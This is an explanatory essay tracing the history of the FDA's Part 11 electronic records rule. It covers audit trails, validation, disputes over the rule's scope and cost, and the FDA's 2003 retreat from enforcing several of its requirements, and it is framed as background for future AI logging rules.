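# Why the FDA's electronic records rule was scaled back, and what it suggests for AI logging rules

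## What Part 11 requires, and the terms needed to discuss it

Part 11 (Title 21, Part 11 of the Code of Federal Regulations) is a 1997 rule of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees medicines, medical devices and much of the food supply. It sets the conditions under which companies may keep required records on a computer instead of on paper, and sign them electronically. In 2003, after years of complaints about cost and scope, the FDA announced that it would interpret the rule narrowly and stop enforcing several of its main requirements. Lawmakers are now writing comparable duties for artificial intelligence. Companies would have to keep logs, which are time-ordered records of events that a system writes automatically while it runs, and technical documentation, which describes how they designed, trained, tested and monitored the system. The question is whether these duties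 repeat the features that caused the trouble with Part 11. The answer depends partly on the cost of compliance and partly on what regulators and patients lose when records are missing.

### Why the records exist

Inspecting a tablet by eye doesn't show whether it is good, and laboratory testing destroys it. A drug maker therefore tests a few tablets and relies on evidence that it made the rest in the same way. The FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) notes that a drug is adulterated under US law if the maker's methods, facilities or controls fall short of current good manufacturing practice, so a company that cannot show how it made a batch has a legal problem even if the batch is fine.

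For drug manufacturers, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Production record review* (2019) and the sections around it require a record of each batch, with dates, equipment, weights, laboratory results, the yield, and the people who performed and checked each significant step. The company's quality control unit must review that record before the batch leaves the plant. If it finds an unexplained discrepancy, it must investigate that batch and any others that may share the fault, including those already on sale. Under *General requirements* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, the manufacturer must keep batch records for at least a year after the batch expires and have them ready for inspectors. Part 820 sets similar duties for device makers.

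The FDA calls requirements of this kind predicate rules, meaning any law or FDA regulation, other than Part 11, that requires a company to keep or submit a record. Part 11 creates no records of its own. It applies when a company chooses to keep a predicate-rule record electronically, and it does not require a signature unless the predicate rule does. For example, a drug maker must record the information listed in the batch record rule, and if it keeps that record electronically, its computer system must handle the record as Part 11 requires.

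The boundary matters because computers produce many files that no rule requires. The FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) gives the example of a commercial program that saves routine activity logs whenever it starts. If the manufacturer does not need those logs as evidence that the software works, Part 11 does not apply to them. Between 2004 and 2021, the FDA also amended Part 11 to exclude records under a series of food rules.

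### Why a changed electronic record leaves no trace

The rule began in 1991, when drug companies asked the FDA how they could go paperless. The FDA based its answer on a difference between paper and databases, which it explained in *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), the notice that published the final rule with replies to public comments. Ink on paper stays where someone put it. People customarily correct an FDA record by crossing out the wrong entry so that it stays legible, and tampering with paper tends to leave physical evidence.

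A database stores a record in separate pieces and assembles them each time someone opens the record. When a user saves a new value in a field, the software normally overwrites the old one, and unless the system also records the change, nothing shows that the field ever held a different value. The displayed record can also be incomplete, because a badly or dishonestly written query can leave out inconvenient entries.

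One commenter said the signature rules seemed to assume that drug makers had an incentive to falsify electronic signatures. The FDA replied that most people have no motive to falsify records, but that in its experience some will when it is easy and unlikely to be discovered. The agency wanted falsification to be harder to carry out casually and easier to detect afterwards, but it never promised to stop a determined forger.

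### The controls

Section 11.10 contains the core of the rule. In the current text (eCFR, *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures*, 1997), it applies to anyone using a closed system, meaning one where the people responsible for the records also control access to the system.

The company must first validate the system, which means showing through documented testing that it works accurately and consistently and that people can detect invalid or altered records in it. Off-the-shelf software is not exempt. One commenter argued that vendors had already validated such software, but the FDA answered that it usually came with disclaimers about its fitness for use.

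Part 11 also entitles inspectors to accurate and complete copies of records, in both human-readable and electronic form. The FDA insisted on electronic copies because a printout may lack the audit trail, and because it wanted to search company data with the same kind of tools the companies used. Records must also remain retrievable for as long as the predicate rule requires. One firm said that it replaced its systems about every three years and might have to keep the retired ones. The FDA replied that converting the old records would normally be enough.

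The audit trail is the most important control for the rest of this history. It is a secure, computer-generated record of who created, changed or deleted an entry, and when. A change must not obscure the earlier information, and the company must keep the trail at least as long as the record it belongs to. The FDA's draft covered every time a system wrote to a file, including temporary files and memory buffers. After objections, the agency limited the requirement to the actions of human operators. If an operator types a lot number, backspaces over a mistake and then presses return, the trail shows one entry, because nothing is saved until the operator presses return. The trail also records any later correction, as well as commands such as opening a valve or switching off an alarm. Operators must not be able to write or edit the trail themselves.

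Part 11 limits system access to authorised people, and authority checks restrict each person to particular acts, such as signing or altering a record. Sequence checks prevent steps from happening out of order, such as signing off on a production step before anyone has performed it. Device checks confirm that a command came from a permitted workstation.

The remaining controls cover staff, policies and manuals. People who build, maintain or use the system need suitable education, training and experience. Written policies must hold individuals responsible for whatever they do under their electronic signatures. The company must also control the manuals that describe how the system works, partly because instructions for changing the security settings would help a forger. It must keep a history of revisions to these manuals.

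An open system, where outsiders control access, needs the same controls as appropriate, plus measures such as encryption. In the FDA's example, a sales representative's own laptop is a closed system, but records the representative stores with a public online service are in an open one.

Several companies asked to apply only the controls they judged necessary, but the agency refused. It said that sequence and device checks depended on circumstances and that everything else in section 11.10 applied in all cases. Firms could decide how to meet a requirement and how stringently, but not whether it was worth applying to a given record.

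A signed electronic record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review or approval. Each signature must belong to one person, whose identity the company has verified, and must stay linked to its record so that nobody can transfer it to another record by ordinary means. A signature that doesn't use biometrics needs at least two components, typically a user name and a password. Before using electronic signatures, a company must certify to the FDA, in a document signed by hand, that it intends them to be legally binding.

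### One result, three kinds of record

Suppose a laboratory measures the active ingredient in a batch of tablets, which must be 95 to 105 percent of the amount on the label. The first result is 94.1 percent, which fails. By the end of the day the record reads 98.3 percent, which passes. How much an inspector can later find out about the change depends on where the analyst recorded the results.

| | Paper notebook | Database without a trail | Database with a Part 11 audit trail |
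|---|---|---|---|
| Result on record | 98.3 | 98.3 | 98.3 |
| Earlier result | 94.1, legible under the crossing-out | Gone | 94.1 |
| Who changed it, and when | Initials and date beside the correction, if the analyst followed procedure | Unknown | User account, date and time |
| Reason | A handwritten note, if the predicate rule calls for one | Unknown | Not required by Part 11; recorded if the predicate rule calls for it |

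Part 11 does not require a reason for every change to a record. One commenter asked for that requirement, but the FDA declined because predicate rules already required reasons where they mattered. One example is the rule for animal and laboratory safety studies, reproduced in FindLaw's *Conduct of a nonclinical laboratory study*. Under that rule, handwritten data must be recorded in ink, and any change, on paper or in an automated system, must leave the original entry visible and include the reason, the date and the name of the person responsible.

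Even with the full trail, the inspector cannot tell which number is right. The analyst may have honestly corrected a misread figure, or may have run fresh samples until one passed, which the FDA calls testing into compliance. An analyst can also change a result without retyping a number. Many laboratories use chromatography, which separates a sample into its components and plots each as a peak, and moving the baseline under a peak can make it larger or smaller. In its 2018 guidance, the FDA therefore expects drug makers to keep every reprocessed result and every failed result, even one that an investigation has properly set aside.

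Audit trails also have more mundane weaknesses. If five analysts share a login, the trail identifies an account and not a person. Someone also has to review the trail. The 2018 guidance compares this to checking cross-outs on paper, and assigns it to whoever reviews the rest of the record. Finally, a trail starts only at the first save. If an analyst writes 94.1 on scrap paper, throws it away and enters 98.3, the trail will show no change, which is why the same guidance forbids recording results on scrap paper.

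### Kinds of rule, and ways of not enforcing one

A prescriptive rule specifies the method a company must use. Part 11's audit trail requirement is prescriptive because it calls for a computer-generated, time-stamped record, and no other safeguard will satisfy it. An outcome-based rule specifies a result and lets the company choose how to achieve it. For example, Part 11 requires companies to protect records so that they can be retrieved accurately throughout the retention period, which a company might do by using microfilm, converting the files or keeping an old machine.

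Part 11 therefore mixes the two, and people argued about this before the rule was final. Some commenters called the draft overly prescriptive and wanted the FDA to require only that companies design suitable safeguards and validate them. The FDA responded that the rule allowed any signature technology and set no numerical security standards or fixed interval for testing devices. Both descriptions were fair, since the rule was flexible about technology but strict about which controls a company had to have.

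Under a risk-based approach, the strength of a control depends on the harm its failure could cause. The FDA's 2026 guidance for device makers compares two versions of a program that orders and delivers materials to the production line. In one, a qualified person checks the materials before use, so a software error should cause only inconvenience. In the other, the software does the checking, and the FDA expects more rigorous testing because a mix-up could foreseeably make the device unsafe.

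Validation can be modest under such an approach. In another example from that guidance, a manufacturer uses a spreadsheet to graph defects. The tester creates, reads, updates and deletes some data, and sees an error after typing text into a number field by mistake. The manufacturer then restricts the field to numbers and repeats the test. A one-page record of the spreadsheet's purpose, its risk, the tests, the fault, the fix, the tester and the date is enough.

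A legacy system is one already in use when a new rule takes effect. For Part 11, that means a system in use before 20 August 1997, such as a laboratory database installed in 1995. Companies asked the FDA to exempt legacy systems, and in 1997 it refused. Entries made before the effective date could stay as they were, but any change to them from that date on needed an audit trail.

Guidance is an agency's non-binding statement of how it reads a rule. The FDA announced its retreat in a guidance document, *Part 11, Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (2003). In it, the word "should" marks a recommendation, and a company may take another route that satisfies the regulation. The document is also the standard example of enforcement discretion, an agency's announced choice not to act against certain violations while the rule stays on the books. The FDA said it did not intend to enforce Part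 11's own audit trail requirement, among others, although that requirement, section 11.10(e), remained law. The predicate rules kept their full force, so a drug maker that erased the 94.1 percent result would still have broken the requirement to keep complete data from its laboratory tests.

The FDA meant that arrangement to last while it re-examined the rule. In its February 2026 guidance, it still refers companies to the 2003 policy. The FDA Group, a consultancy, reported that the July 2026 federal rulemaking agenda lists a proposed update to Part 11.

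## 1991 to 1997: from a request for paperless records to a rule for every record

Part 11 began with a narrower question about signatures. In 1991 drug companies were developing computer systems to replace paper in their factories, but the drug manufacturing rules required people to sign or initial records, and the FDA took that to mean in ink. The industry's requests appear in the reference list of the FDA's *Electronic Identification/Signature Working Group Progress Report* (1992), which includes the memo of a May 1991 meeting with the Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association (the drug makers' trade group), an August letter from a quality assurance director at Pfizer, and an October petition from the drug company Burroughs Wellcome.

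Many in the industry thought the existing rules already allowed electronic identification everywhere except in the section on master production records, which required a full handwritten signature. They wanted the FDA to say so in a policy statement and amend that section later. In December 1991 the FDA told the association that it disagreed. The batch record rule requires only the "identification" of the people who performed and checked each step, but inspectors had always expected a signature there. In 1978 the agency had also rejected employee codes as a substitute, because they were easy to falsify and using one did not feel like signing.

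The question then spread beyond drugs. Paul Motise, the FDA official who chaired the working group, searched the agency's documents for "sign", "signature" and their variants, and found them in 132 sections of the FDA's regulations. None of those sections defined a signature. The group concluded that every centre in the agency had a stake in the answer. It recommended an advance notice, which is a call for comments before an agency drafts a rule, followed by a single regulation if the comments supported it.

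No scandal over electronic records prompted this work. The group reported that inspectors had not yet encountered problems with electronic signatures, and its lawyer found no reported case of the government prosecuting anyone for a false one. But inspectors had found computer systems that were poorly validated or not validated at all, and the group expected electronic records to be easier to falsify without detection.

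### What the commenters offered

The FDA published the advance notice in July 1992 and received 53 comments. According to the agency's 1994 proposed rule, *Electronic Signatures; Electronic Records*, 27 came from drug makers, eight from computer system developers, six from trade associations and only two from device makers. One device association had thought the notice did not apply to its industry. That misunderstanding led the agency to ask device makers specifically for their views in 1994, according to The Gray Sheet's *Device Industry Comments on FDA Electronic Signature Policy Sought*.

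Many commenters wanted permission to sign with a user name and password. The working group had suggested requiring handwritten signatures or biometric methods, such as voice prints and retinal scans, for the most important documents and allowing weaker methods for less important ones. Commenters objected that biometric technology was immature, expensive and awkward for workers in masks and gloves. Two put the price of a biometric device at $1,800 to $4,000.

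Commenters argued that passwords could be safe enough if companies combined them with other controls. The FDA's summary lists 20 such controls, including validation, access limits, authority checks, terminal checks, written policies on accountability and time-stamped audit trails. The agency accepted the argument and wrote most of the list into its draft. The broad audit trail wording that the FDA later had to narrow, "all write-to-file operations", also came from this list.

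The advance notice had also raised the possibility of stricter signature requirements for records of greater regulatory significance. Commenters generally opposed this. One reasoned that a handwritten signature is good enough for any record, so an equally secure substitute should be too. The FDA dropped the idea and kept only the distinction between closed and open systems.

The FDA had asked which kinds of signature it should accept for which documents, not whether the audit trail on a complaint file should be as thorough as the one on a batch record. The industry was therefore not turning down a risk-based approach to records. Two commenters favoured security levels that rose with a record's significance, provided that each company could define the levels itself.

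### From signatures to records

The August 1994 proposal covered electronic signatures and electronic records, including records that nobody had to sign. Several commenters objected that this went beyond the 1992 notice, and one wanted to limit the rule to records that already had to be signed, witnessed or initialed. The FDA answered in the preamble to the final rule that a signature is only as trustworthy as the record it appears on, and that people also falsify unsigned records.

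Both points are sound, but the change altered the purpose of the controls. Commenters had offered them as conditions for using a password instead of a handwritten signature. The controls now applied to any electronic record that an FDA regulation required, including those in systems where nobody signed anything. The title changed to match, from "Electronic Signatures; Electronic Records" in the 1994 proposal to "Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures" in the final rule.

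The FDA received 49 comments on the proposal, including 25 from manufacturers and 11 from trade associations. Many expressed general support, and a number called it a good example of cooperation between the agency and industry. Supporters expected faster exchange of information, fewer errors and lower storage costs. One commenter described the rule as a milestone on the "information superhighway", and two asked for it to take effect sooner. In its *Citizen Petition* (2004), the Industry Coalition on 21 CFR Part 11 asked the FDA to revoke the rule, objecting to its prescriptive method, but still agreed that it had addressed important security concerns.

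### The disputes in the preamble

Most commenters who addressed the question wanted a regulation. Two wanted guidelines or a voluntary regulation, and one of these said that the FDA was moving from tools for communication to tools for enforcement. The FDA replied that it needed uniform, enforceable standards, and cited some of the comments as evidence. One commenter thought that supervisors should be able to replace a subordinate's signature on a record with their own, which the FDA regarded as falsification. Others argued that a password alone should count as a signature, that people could use the names of their children or pets as passwords, and that changing a password every two years was enough.

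The agency also had a legal reason for issuing a regulation, since existing regulations required signatures and guidance could not change what they meant. That is a good argument for a regulation that permits electronic signatures, but it does not settle how many controls it should contain or whether they should apply to unsigned records.

Some commenters found the draft too prescriptive, while others wanted more detail. One praised the FDA for leaving companies free to choose their signature technology, and another asked for more detailed software requirements for laboratories. Commenters objected both that the provision on lost identification cards "excessively prescribes 'how to'" and that it should have treated each kind of card separately. The FDA kept the structure and softened the wording in several places. The draft had required systems to detect altered records "conclusively", and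 the agency deleted that word after commenters called the requirement unattainable. It also replaced "true" copies with "accurate and complete" ones, so that companies would not have to keep obsolete machines just to reproduce a format.

Two commenters argued that a control with no equivalent on paper should apply only where electronic systems posed an identified and unique risk. The FDA agreed that the comparison with paper was right where it was valid, but said that it often was not. Investigators who suspect a forged paper record can examine the handwriting, date the ink, and look for erasures or for impressions on the sheets underneath. The FDA knew of no comparable methods for electronic records. People can also lend or lose passwords, which they cannot do with handwritten signatures. The agency concluded that it should judge electronic controls on their own merits.

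The FDA's case is strongest for the audit trail, which records corrections that would show as crossed-out text on paper but that a database would not otherwise preserve. The case is weaker for some other controls. For example, companies that keep paper records also have instruction manuals, but Part 11 requires a revision history only for manuals that describe the electronic system.

Commenters also disagreed about timing. One asked for at least 18 months to modify and validate systems. Another suggested that companies keep their existing systems until they next made major changes, or for five years, whichever came first. The FDA allowed five months. It said an exemption for existing systems might let a company share passwords, skip validation or refuse inspectors access to its systems.

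### One set of controls for every record

The FDA said in its small-business analysis that it had decided not to vary the extent and stringency of controls by type of record. It presented this as a benefit to companies, which could then "decide for themselves what level of controls are worthwhile in each case". But it had also refused to let them choose which of the section 11.10 controls to apply.

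Together, these two positions gave companies discretion but little protection. A company could validate the system that held its operating procedures less thoroughly than the one that held its batch records, but the rule did not specify how much validation was enough, and an inspector could disagree with the company's choice. Official tiers would have been less flexible on paper, but companies would have known when they had done enough.

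One commenter objected that a $100,000 transaction in a closed system could face fewer controls than a $1 transaction in an open one. The FDA replied that companies could adjust their controls to any factor they chose, including money, and did not change the text. It also refused to write separate standards for small companies, saying that weaker rules would threaten the integrity of their records.

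The agency did hold back in other ways. It counted 17 stricter controls that commenters had suggested and it had rejected. The examples it gave were:

- examining and certifying the people who perform certain important tasks
- allowing only cryptographic methods for linking a signature to its record
- writing separate controls for every possible pairing of two identification methods
- writing separate controls for every type of identification card
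- recording in the audit trail the reason for each change

Some of these would have been expensive, and the list supports the FDA's claim that it had sought a middle course. But all five would have made the controls on each system stricter, so rejecting them did not reduce the number of systems the rule covered. That number would matter more to a company with hundreds of systems.

### Fifty recordkeepers

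US agencies must estimate how many hours their paperwork requirements will take. The FDA did this for four sections of Part 11, on closed systems, open systems, signed records, and passwords. It assumed that 50 recordkeepers a year would spend 40 hours apiece on each section, or 8,000 hours in all. It added 1,000 hours for 1,000 companies to certify that their electronic signatures were binding. The FDA had published the same recordkeeping figures with the 1994 proposal, before it read the 49 comments.

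The same preamble counts the small organisations that the rule might affect: more than 3,221 small device companies, 504 small drug companies and about 2,204 blood and plasma establishments outside the government and the Red Cross, most of them nonprofit. The total is nearly 6,000, excluding large companies and food producers. Not all of these organisations kept records on computers, so the total is an upper limit for those groups. Even so, 50 is less than one percent of it. The FDA reported that 198 people had emailed it for the text of the proposal.

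The estimate was also internally inconsistent. Any company that certified its electronic signatures would be signing electronic records, so it would have to comply with both the section on signed records and the section on basic system controls. If 1,000 companies spent 40 hours on each of those two sections, they would need 80,000 hours, ten times the published total for all four sections.

Two years later the FDA revised the figures in its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (1999).

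| Part 11 section | 1997 estimate | Hours | 1999 estimate | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.10, closed systems | 50 × 40 hours | 2,000 | 2,250 × 20 hours | 45,000 |
| 11.30, open systems | 50 × 40 hours | 2,000 | 2,250 × 20 hours | 45,000 |
| 11.50, signed records | 50 × 40 hours | 2,000 | 4,500 × 20 hours | 90,000 |
| 11.300, codes and passwords | 50 × 40 hours | 2,000 | 4,500 × 20 hours | 90,000 |
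| **Recordkeeping total** | | **8,000** | | **270,000** |
| 11.100, certification | 1,000 × 1 hour | 1,000 | 4,500 × 1 hour | 4,500 |

The new recordkeeping total was almost 34 times the old one, even though the FDA had halved the hours per company. The revision also removed the inconsistency by making the number of companies certifying signatures match the number keeping signed records.

Neither version covered the full cost of the rule. The FDA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request* (1997), which sent the first figures to the White House budget office for review, described a mostly one-time effort to write operating procedures, validate systems and certify signatures. It stated that there were no capital, operating or maintenance costs. In the preamble to the rule, published three months earlier, the FDA had said that companies needing "wholesale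 technology replacements" might face much higher costs than others.

### The argument that a voluntary rule costs nothing

The FDA addressed the larger costs by pointing out that Part 11 did not require anyone to keep electronic records. A company would presumably switch only if it expected the benefits to exceed the costs, including the cost of complying with Part 11. The agency concluded that "the industry will incur no net costs as a result of this rule".

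For a company that still kept everything on paper in 1997, the rule only added the option of keeping records electronically. The company could ignore that option if it was too expensive.

A company that already kept its records on a computer was in a different position, because the rule imposed new requirements on a system it had already bought. Suppose the laboratory database installed in 1995 will save the laboratory $100,000 over its remaining life compared with going back to paper. If making it comply with Part 11 costs $60,000, the laboratory will pay, because it will still be $40,000 better off than on paper. By the FDA's reasoning, this company's benefits exceed its costs. But the laboratory had the $100,000 saving before the rule, so the rule has left it $60,000 worse off, less whatever it gains from being able to sign and submit records electronically. If the upgrade cost $150,000,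 the laboratory would return to paper and lose the whole $100,000.

The FDA acknowledged part of this, noting that some small organisations submitted records on paper but archived them electronically, and that they would have to make their systems conform. It answered that they could then enjoy "all the other benefits of electronic recordkeeping", and that none should therefore lose overall. But a company with a working database already had several of the benefits the FDA listed, such as cheaper storage and easier analysis of trends.

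The agency also expected most companies to need few changes, if any, because commenters had suggested nearly all the controls. But those suggestions showed what informed companies and software developers thought a good system should do, not what the systems in use did. On time stamps, the FDA reasoned that every computer has a clock and that software applies the date automatically. But an audit trail must also preserve the old value, which a clock does not do.

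The FDA's position was defensible if the older systems had never been acceptable, because the cost of fixing them was then the cost of obeying the law. The agency also said that an inspector's silence did not amount to approval. This defence is strong for electronic signatures in drug manufacturing, because the FDA had said in 1991 that its rules did not allow them. It is weaker in other fields. The 1992 working group reported that the FDA's biologics centre already accepted electronic identification in blood bank systems that were validated and secure and kept an audit trail of corrections to critical information. The agency's food centre accepted computer-coded endorsements in its rules for low-acid canned food. Companies in those fields had reason to think they were complying.

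Paper was also not always a practical alternative. The FDA told companies that doubted their systems that they were "free to continue to use traditional signatures and paper documents", which assumed that the companies still used paper. In its 1994 notice, the FDA had noted that paper can contaminate some highly controlled manufacturing areas and carry dangerous compounds to workers.

The argument also had a legal effect. US law requires an agency to analyse the alternatives when a rule will have a significant economic impact on many small organisations. One commenter said that Part 11 would have such an impact, even if it was beneficial, and that the FDA therefore had to do a full analysis. The agency replied that only adverse effects counted, and the Commissioner certified that the rule would have none on balance. The FDA still wrote a short analysis, which described the kinds of company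 that might face higher costs but gave no dollar estimate for upgrading existing systems.

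## 1997 to 2002: how the cost of compliance grew

Within about five years of the final rule, analysts estimated the cost of complying with Part 11 at $100 million or more for a single drug company and $5 billion for the industry. The text of the rule had not changed, but companies had started to count the systems it might cover, and the FDA had not yet settled which systems it covered or how much work each one needed.

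### The quiet years

Most companies paid little attention to Part 11 at first. According to a history of the rule in the trade publication Medical Device Network, written from the device industry's point of view, companies and the FDA were busy in 1999 with the year-2000 problem, the risk that older programs storing years as two digits would read 2000 as 1900. *From Paper to Digital* (2005), an article in MPO, a magazine for device manufacturers, reports that the FDA began enforcing Part 11 aggressively only in January 2000, when many software companies started to release products designed for it.

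The delay probably raised the eventual cost, because companies had just paid to correct the dates in their old systems and then had to return to many of them to add audit trails and access controls. The date work had also taken longer and cost more than drug makers expected. That experience soured the industry on further computer projects, according to Pharmaceutical Manufacturing's *The Paperless Chase* (2003).

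### A timetable with no end date

The FDA set out its approach to enforcement in a May 1999 compliance policy guide for its own staff, published that July as *Enforcement Policy* (1999). Staff would decide case by case whether to act against a company that did not fully comply. They would consider the number and kind of violations, the effect on products and data, the company's plans for fixing the problem, and its past record. A missing audit trail, for example, would be highly significant if the data contained discrepancies and employees denied having made the entries.

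These distinctions resemble the risk-based approach that the FDA adopted later, but they only guided staff who had already found a violation. Companies still had to budget for all of the required work. The FDA repeated that it had not exempted legacy systems. It expected companies to have the written procedures in place already, along with a "reasonable timetable" for modifying any system that fell short. Until a company reached full compliance, investigators would watch its records more closely.

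The FDA did not say how long a reasonable timetable was. David Wilson, a British computer consultant, told Pharmaceutical Manufacturing that the year-2000 problem at least had a definite date, while Part 11 had none. According to the same article, Solvay Pharmaceuticals considered itself ahead of most companies. It had written a master plan, trained its staff, and begun an inventory of its legacy systems, and it planned to write a corrective plan for each one afterward. It put the operations that generate raw data first and left out its legal and personnel departments. In 2003 it was two or three months behind on the inventory and did not expect to comply fully before 2010, 13 years after the rule took effect.

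### The coalition and the draft guidances

In 1999 the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA) gave the FDA a white paper on the drug industry's concerns about Part 11. The same trade group, under an earlier name, had raised electronic signatures with the agency in 1991. The FDA did not want to hold separate talks with every industry it regulated, so it asked PhRMA to form a coalition that could speak for all of them. The coalition first met in the summer of 2000 and met with the FDA that September.

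When the Industry Coalition on 21 CFR Part 11 (2003) commented on a later FDA draft in April 2003, it had 14 member associations and a chair from PhRMA. The associations represented makers of drugs, medical devices, cosmetics and dietary supplements, as well as blood centres and the grain and feed trade. The FDA had applied one set of controls to the records of all these industries, which otherwise had little in common.

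Demand for advice was already clear in June 2000, when the FDA and the Parenteral Drug Association held a conference in Philadelphia on the technical side of the rule. The FDA's *Summary of the Public Conference on the Technical Implementation* reports that 900 people attended and that industry wanted guidance soon, starting with the easier topics. Participants said products existed to meet the technical requirements, but as "a mosaic of parts" that each company had to assemble for itself. Suppliers wanted stable requirements, and they wanted customers to ask for specific features instead of "Part 11 compliance".

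At the close, an FDA official, John Marzilli, promised guidance on subjects including validation, audit trails, time stamps, archiving and how to identify a required record. The agency then opened public dockets for comments on six topics, listed in *21 CFR Part 11 Guidance Documents*, but how to identify a required record was not one of them. The FDA told the coalition that guidance on scope was "on a separate track".

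Five drafts followed, the first of them four years after the rule took effect.

| Draft | Date | What the FDA proposed | Industry's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | September 2001 | Documented testing of every system under Part 11, including purchased software | Device makers said their existing rules already required it |
| Glossary | September 2001 | Common definitions for the series | The FDA already had a similar glossary |
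| Time stamps | February 2002 | Companies should be clear about which time zone a system uses | Welcomed |
| Maintenance of records | September 2002 | Keep the old system running, or move the records to a new one without losing the ability to process them | Preserving the information should be enough |
| Electronic copies | November 2002 | Copies that inspectors could search and manipulate | Too specific about media, such as diskettes |

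The time stamp draft was popular because it reversed earlier advice. According to BioPharm International's *FDA Inspections* (2003), the FDA had advised companies in 1997 to record the signer's local time if their systems spanned several time zones. The draft accepted other arrangements, provided that companies documented them. But companies that had set up their systems to follow the 1997 advice had done so unnecessarily.

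The FDA opened a docket on audit trails but never published a draft on them. By the end of 2002 it had proposed definitions of computer terms and formats for copies, but had issued no draft on the rule's scope. It withdrew all five drafts in February 2003.

### When data becomes a record

Part 11 does not say when data on a computer becomes a record that a predicate rule requires. Suppose a sensor in a drug plant measures the temperature of a tank every second. The control computer holds each reading briefly and then overwrites it. A second program saves one reading a minute, and an operator's screen copies one reading an hour into the batch record. If the hourly values are the only records, Part 11 covers only the batch record system. If the saved readings are also records, the second program needs validation, access controls and an audit trail as well. If even the overwritten readings are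 records, so does the control computer.

The rule's scope determined how many systems a company had to fix. To use invented figures, if each system cost $50,000 to fix, a company with 500 systems covered by the rule would spend $25 million. If a broader reading covered 2,000 systems, it would spend $100 million. This is why scope had more effect on the total than the details of any single control. According to Medical Device Network, every meeting between the coalition and the FDA eventually returned to the question of scope.

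Other statements pushed companies towards the broad reading. In its 1999 policy, the FDA said Part 11 covered even signatures that no rule required, if they appeared in a required record. In *Part 11 Moves the Focus of Regulatory Compliance Beyond the Manufacturing Operation*, an article for the technology analysts AMR Research, Roddy Martin listed records well outside the factory that he thought the rule covered, including records of the conditions a batch met in transit and of the promotional products that doctors gave to patients.

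The coalition proposed that industry play a large role in deciding when the rule covered a document, according to The Tan Sheet's *Part 11 Industry Participation Advocated To Solve FDA Scope Issue*. Companies knew their own data best, but they had an interest in keeping the rule's coverage narrow. An inspector looking for an inconvenient result would want to see the readings a company had decided were not records. Marzilli had said at the Philadelphia conference that the FDA alone would write its guidance.

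### Audit trails that old systems could not produce

Very few systems in use before August 1997 could generate an audit trail, according to Medical Device Network, and few of the new ones could either. Adding one to a program that overwrites old values means changing the code that writes to the database, and a company that bought the program may not have the source code or a supplier still willing to work on it. A software executive told MPO that some device companies had to replace the old VAX and DEC computers on which they kept records.

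Martin described a cheaper option, in which a company surrounds the old system with a "wrapper", a newer program that manages access and records changes from outside. He named three products that worked this way and a fourth that moved data into a separate archive.

Uncertainty also added to the cost of audit trails. The FDA had declined in 1997 to require that audit trails include the reason for each change, but many later discussions implied that this was required. Software cannot work out a person's reasons, so a company preparing for the stricter reading needed a system that interrupted users to ask for them.

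Some interpretations of Part 11 were too strict to be practical. Pharmaceutical Manufacturing gave the example of a computer that sends updated documents to a client several thousand times a day. On one reading, Part 11 prohibited automatic logins, so a person would have to log in for every update. The article suggested instead sending the data from a secure room where workers signed in at the door.

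The FDA had good reason to want audit trails. A letter from this period concerned a company whose system recorded only the last value an operator entered, a flaw the FDA had warned of in 1997. When equipment detected a non-conforming oxygen potency, the system prompted the operator, accepted a value within the specification, and kept no record of the original. The letter appears in *Warning letters* (2012), a blog post that seems to reproduce an older article from the journal BioPharm.

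### Validation

Validation was not a new idea in 1997. Device makers already had to validate their software, and the FDA had told inspectors to look for it in drug plants. The draft in FDA's *21 CFR Part 11; Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures, Validation* (2001) shows how much work the agency had in mind for each system:

1. The company writes down what it needs the system to do, including what Part 11 and the predicate rules require.
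2. It writes a validation plan, detailed test procedures and, at the end, a report. Designated managers review and approve each one.
3. It checks the installation, then tests the software under normal and extreme conditions, such as a large number of simultaneous users. It records results as measurements where possible, and not just as "pass" or "fail".
4. Where possible, people who did not build the system carry out the validation.
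5. After any change, including a supplier's upgrade or fix, the company works out how much of the testing to repeat.

Purchased software needed extra steps because the buyer usually could not see the source code. The FDA recommended that buyers test every function they would use, research the program's known faults and other users' experience with it, and evaluate how the supplier had developed it, preferably through an audit. It did not consider testing alone sufficient. Hundreds of companies might buy the same laboratory program, and each would need its own evidence that the supplier had built it properly.

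The FDA said that the extent of validation should depend on the risk to the product and the data and on the complexity of the system, but it set no threshold below which a company could do less. A cautious quality manager who wanted to keep only a short file on a simple spreadsheet had no official example to cite of the kind the agency published in 2026. The FDA had also criticised one company in November 1999 for having "no documentation covering Excel application software".

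The fifth step also conflicts with the FDA's accounting. When the FDA (2000) sought renewed approval for its paperwork estimate, it again described the burden of Part 11 as a one-time effort. One company objected that procedures need regular review, and the FDA answered that a company that changed its internal operations had chosen to do so. That answer doesn't fit upgrades issued by suppliers, each of which could require new testing under the 2001 draft.

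According to Martin, over 40 percent of spending on information technology went to regulatory compliance of all kinds. He attributed the high share partly to companies validating each system in isolation, so some of the cost came from poor management and would have existed without Part 11.

### "Computer museums"

The FDA had said in 1997 that companies could normally convert old records to a new system, but some still expected to maintain "computer museums", collections of obsolete machines kept running only to open old files. In its 2004 petition, the coalition said that Part 11 had required manufacturers to retain outdated system documentation "or even the systems themselves".

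The FDA never required companies to keep their old computer systems, but its 2002 draft on maintaining records set demanding conditions for the alternative. Adrian Fergus's *Long-term Storage of Chromatographic Data* explains the agency's two methods. In the "time capsule", a company preserves the original hardware, operating system and software. In "migration", it translates the records into a format that newer systems can read. After migration, users should be able to search, sort and process the records at least as well as before. Even a change of colours on a graph needed a supplementary note if the old colours carried meaning.

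This ruled out the cheapest solution, which was to save each record as a PDF file. Paul Motise, the FDA official who had chaired the 1992 working group, said in 2001 that PDF files were a problem because reviewers could not process the information in them. AdvaMed, the medical device makers' association, replied that archives should preserve the information, but that the ability to manipulate it need not last for decades.

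Chromatography data is the clearest example of why both sides had a case. A PDF of the final graph shows where the analyst drew the baseline under each peak. An inspector needs the original signal, and software that can reprocess it, to see how a different baseline would change the result. This ability matters while the drug is on sale and an investigation might depend on it. It is much less useful for a routine batch that patients used up years ago without complaint. The coalition made this point in 2003, when it asked the FDA to recognise that some records lose value over time and called long-term maintenance one of its "most vexing" problems.

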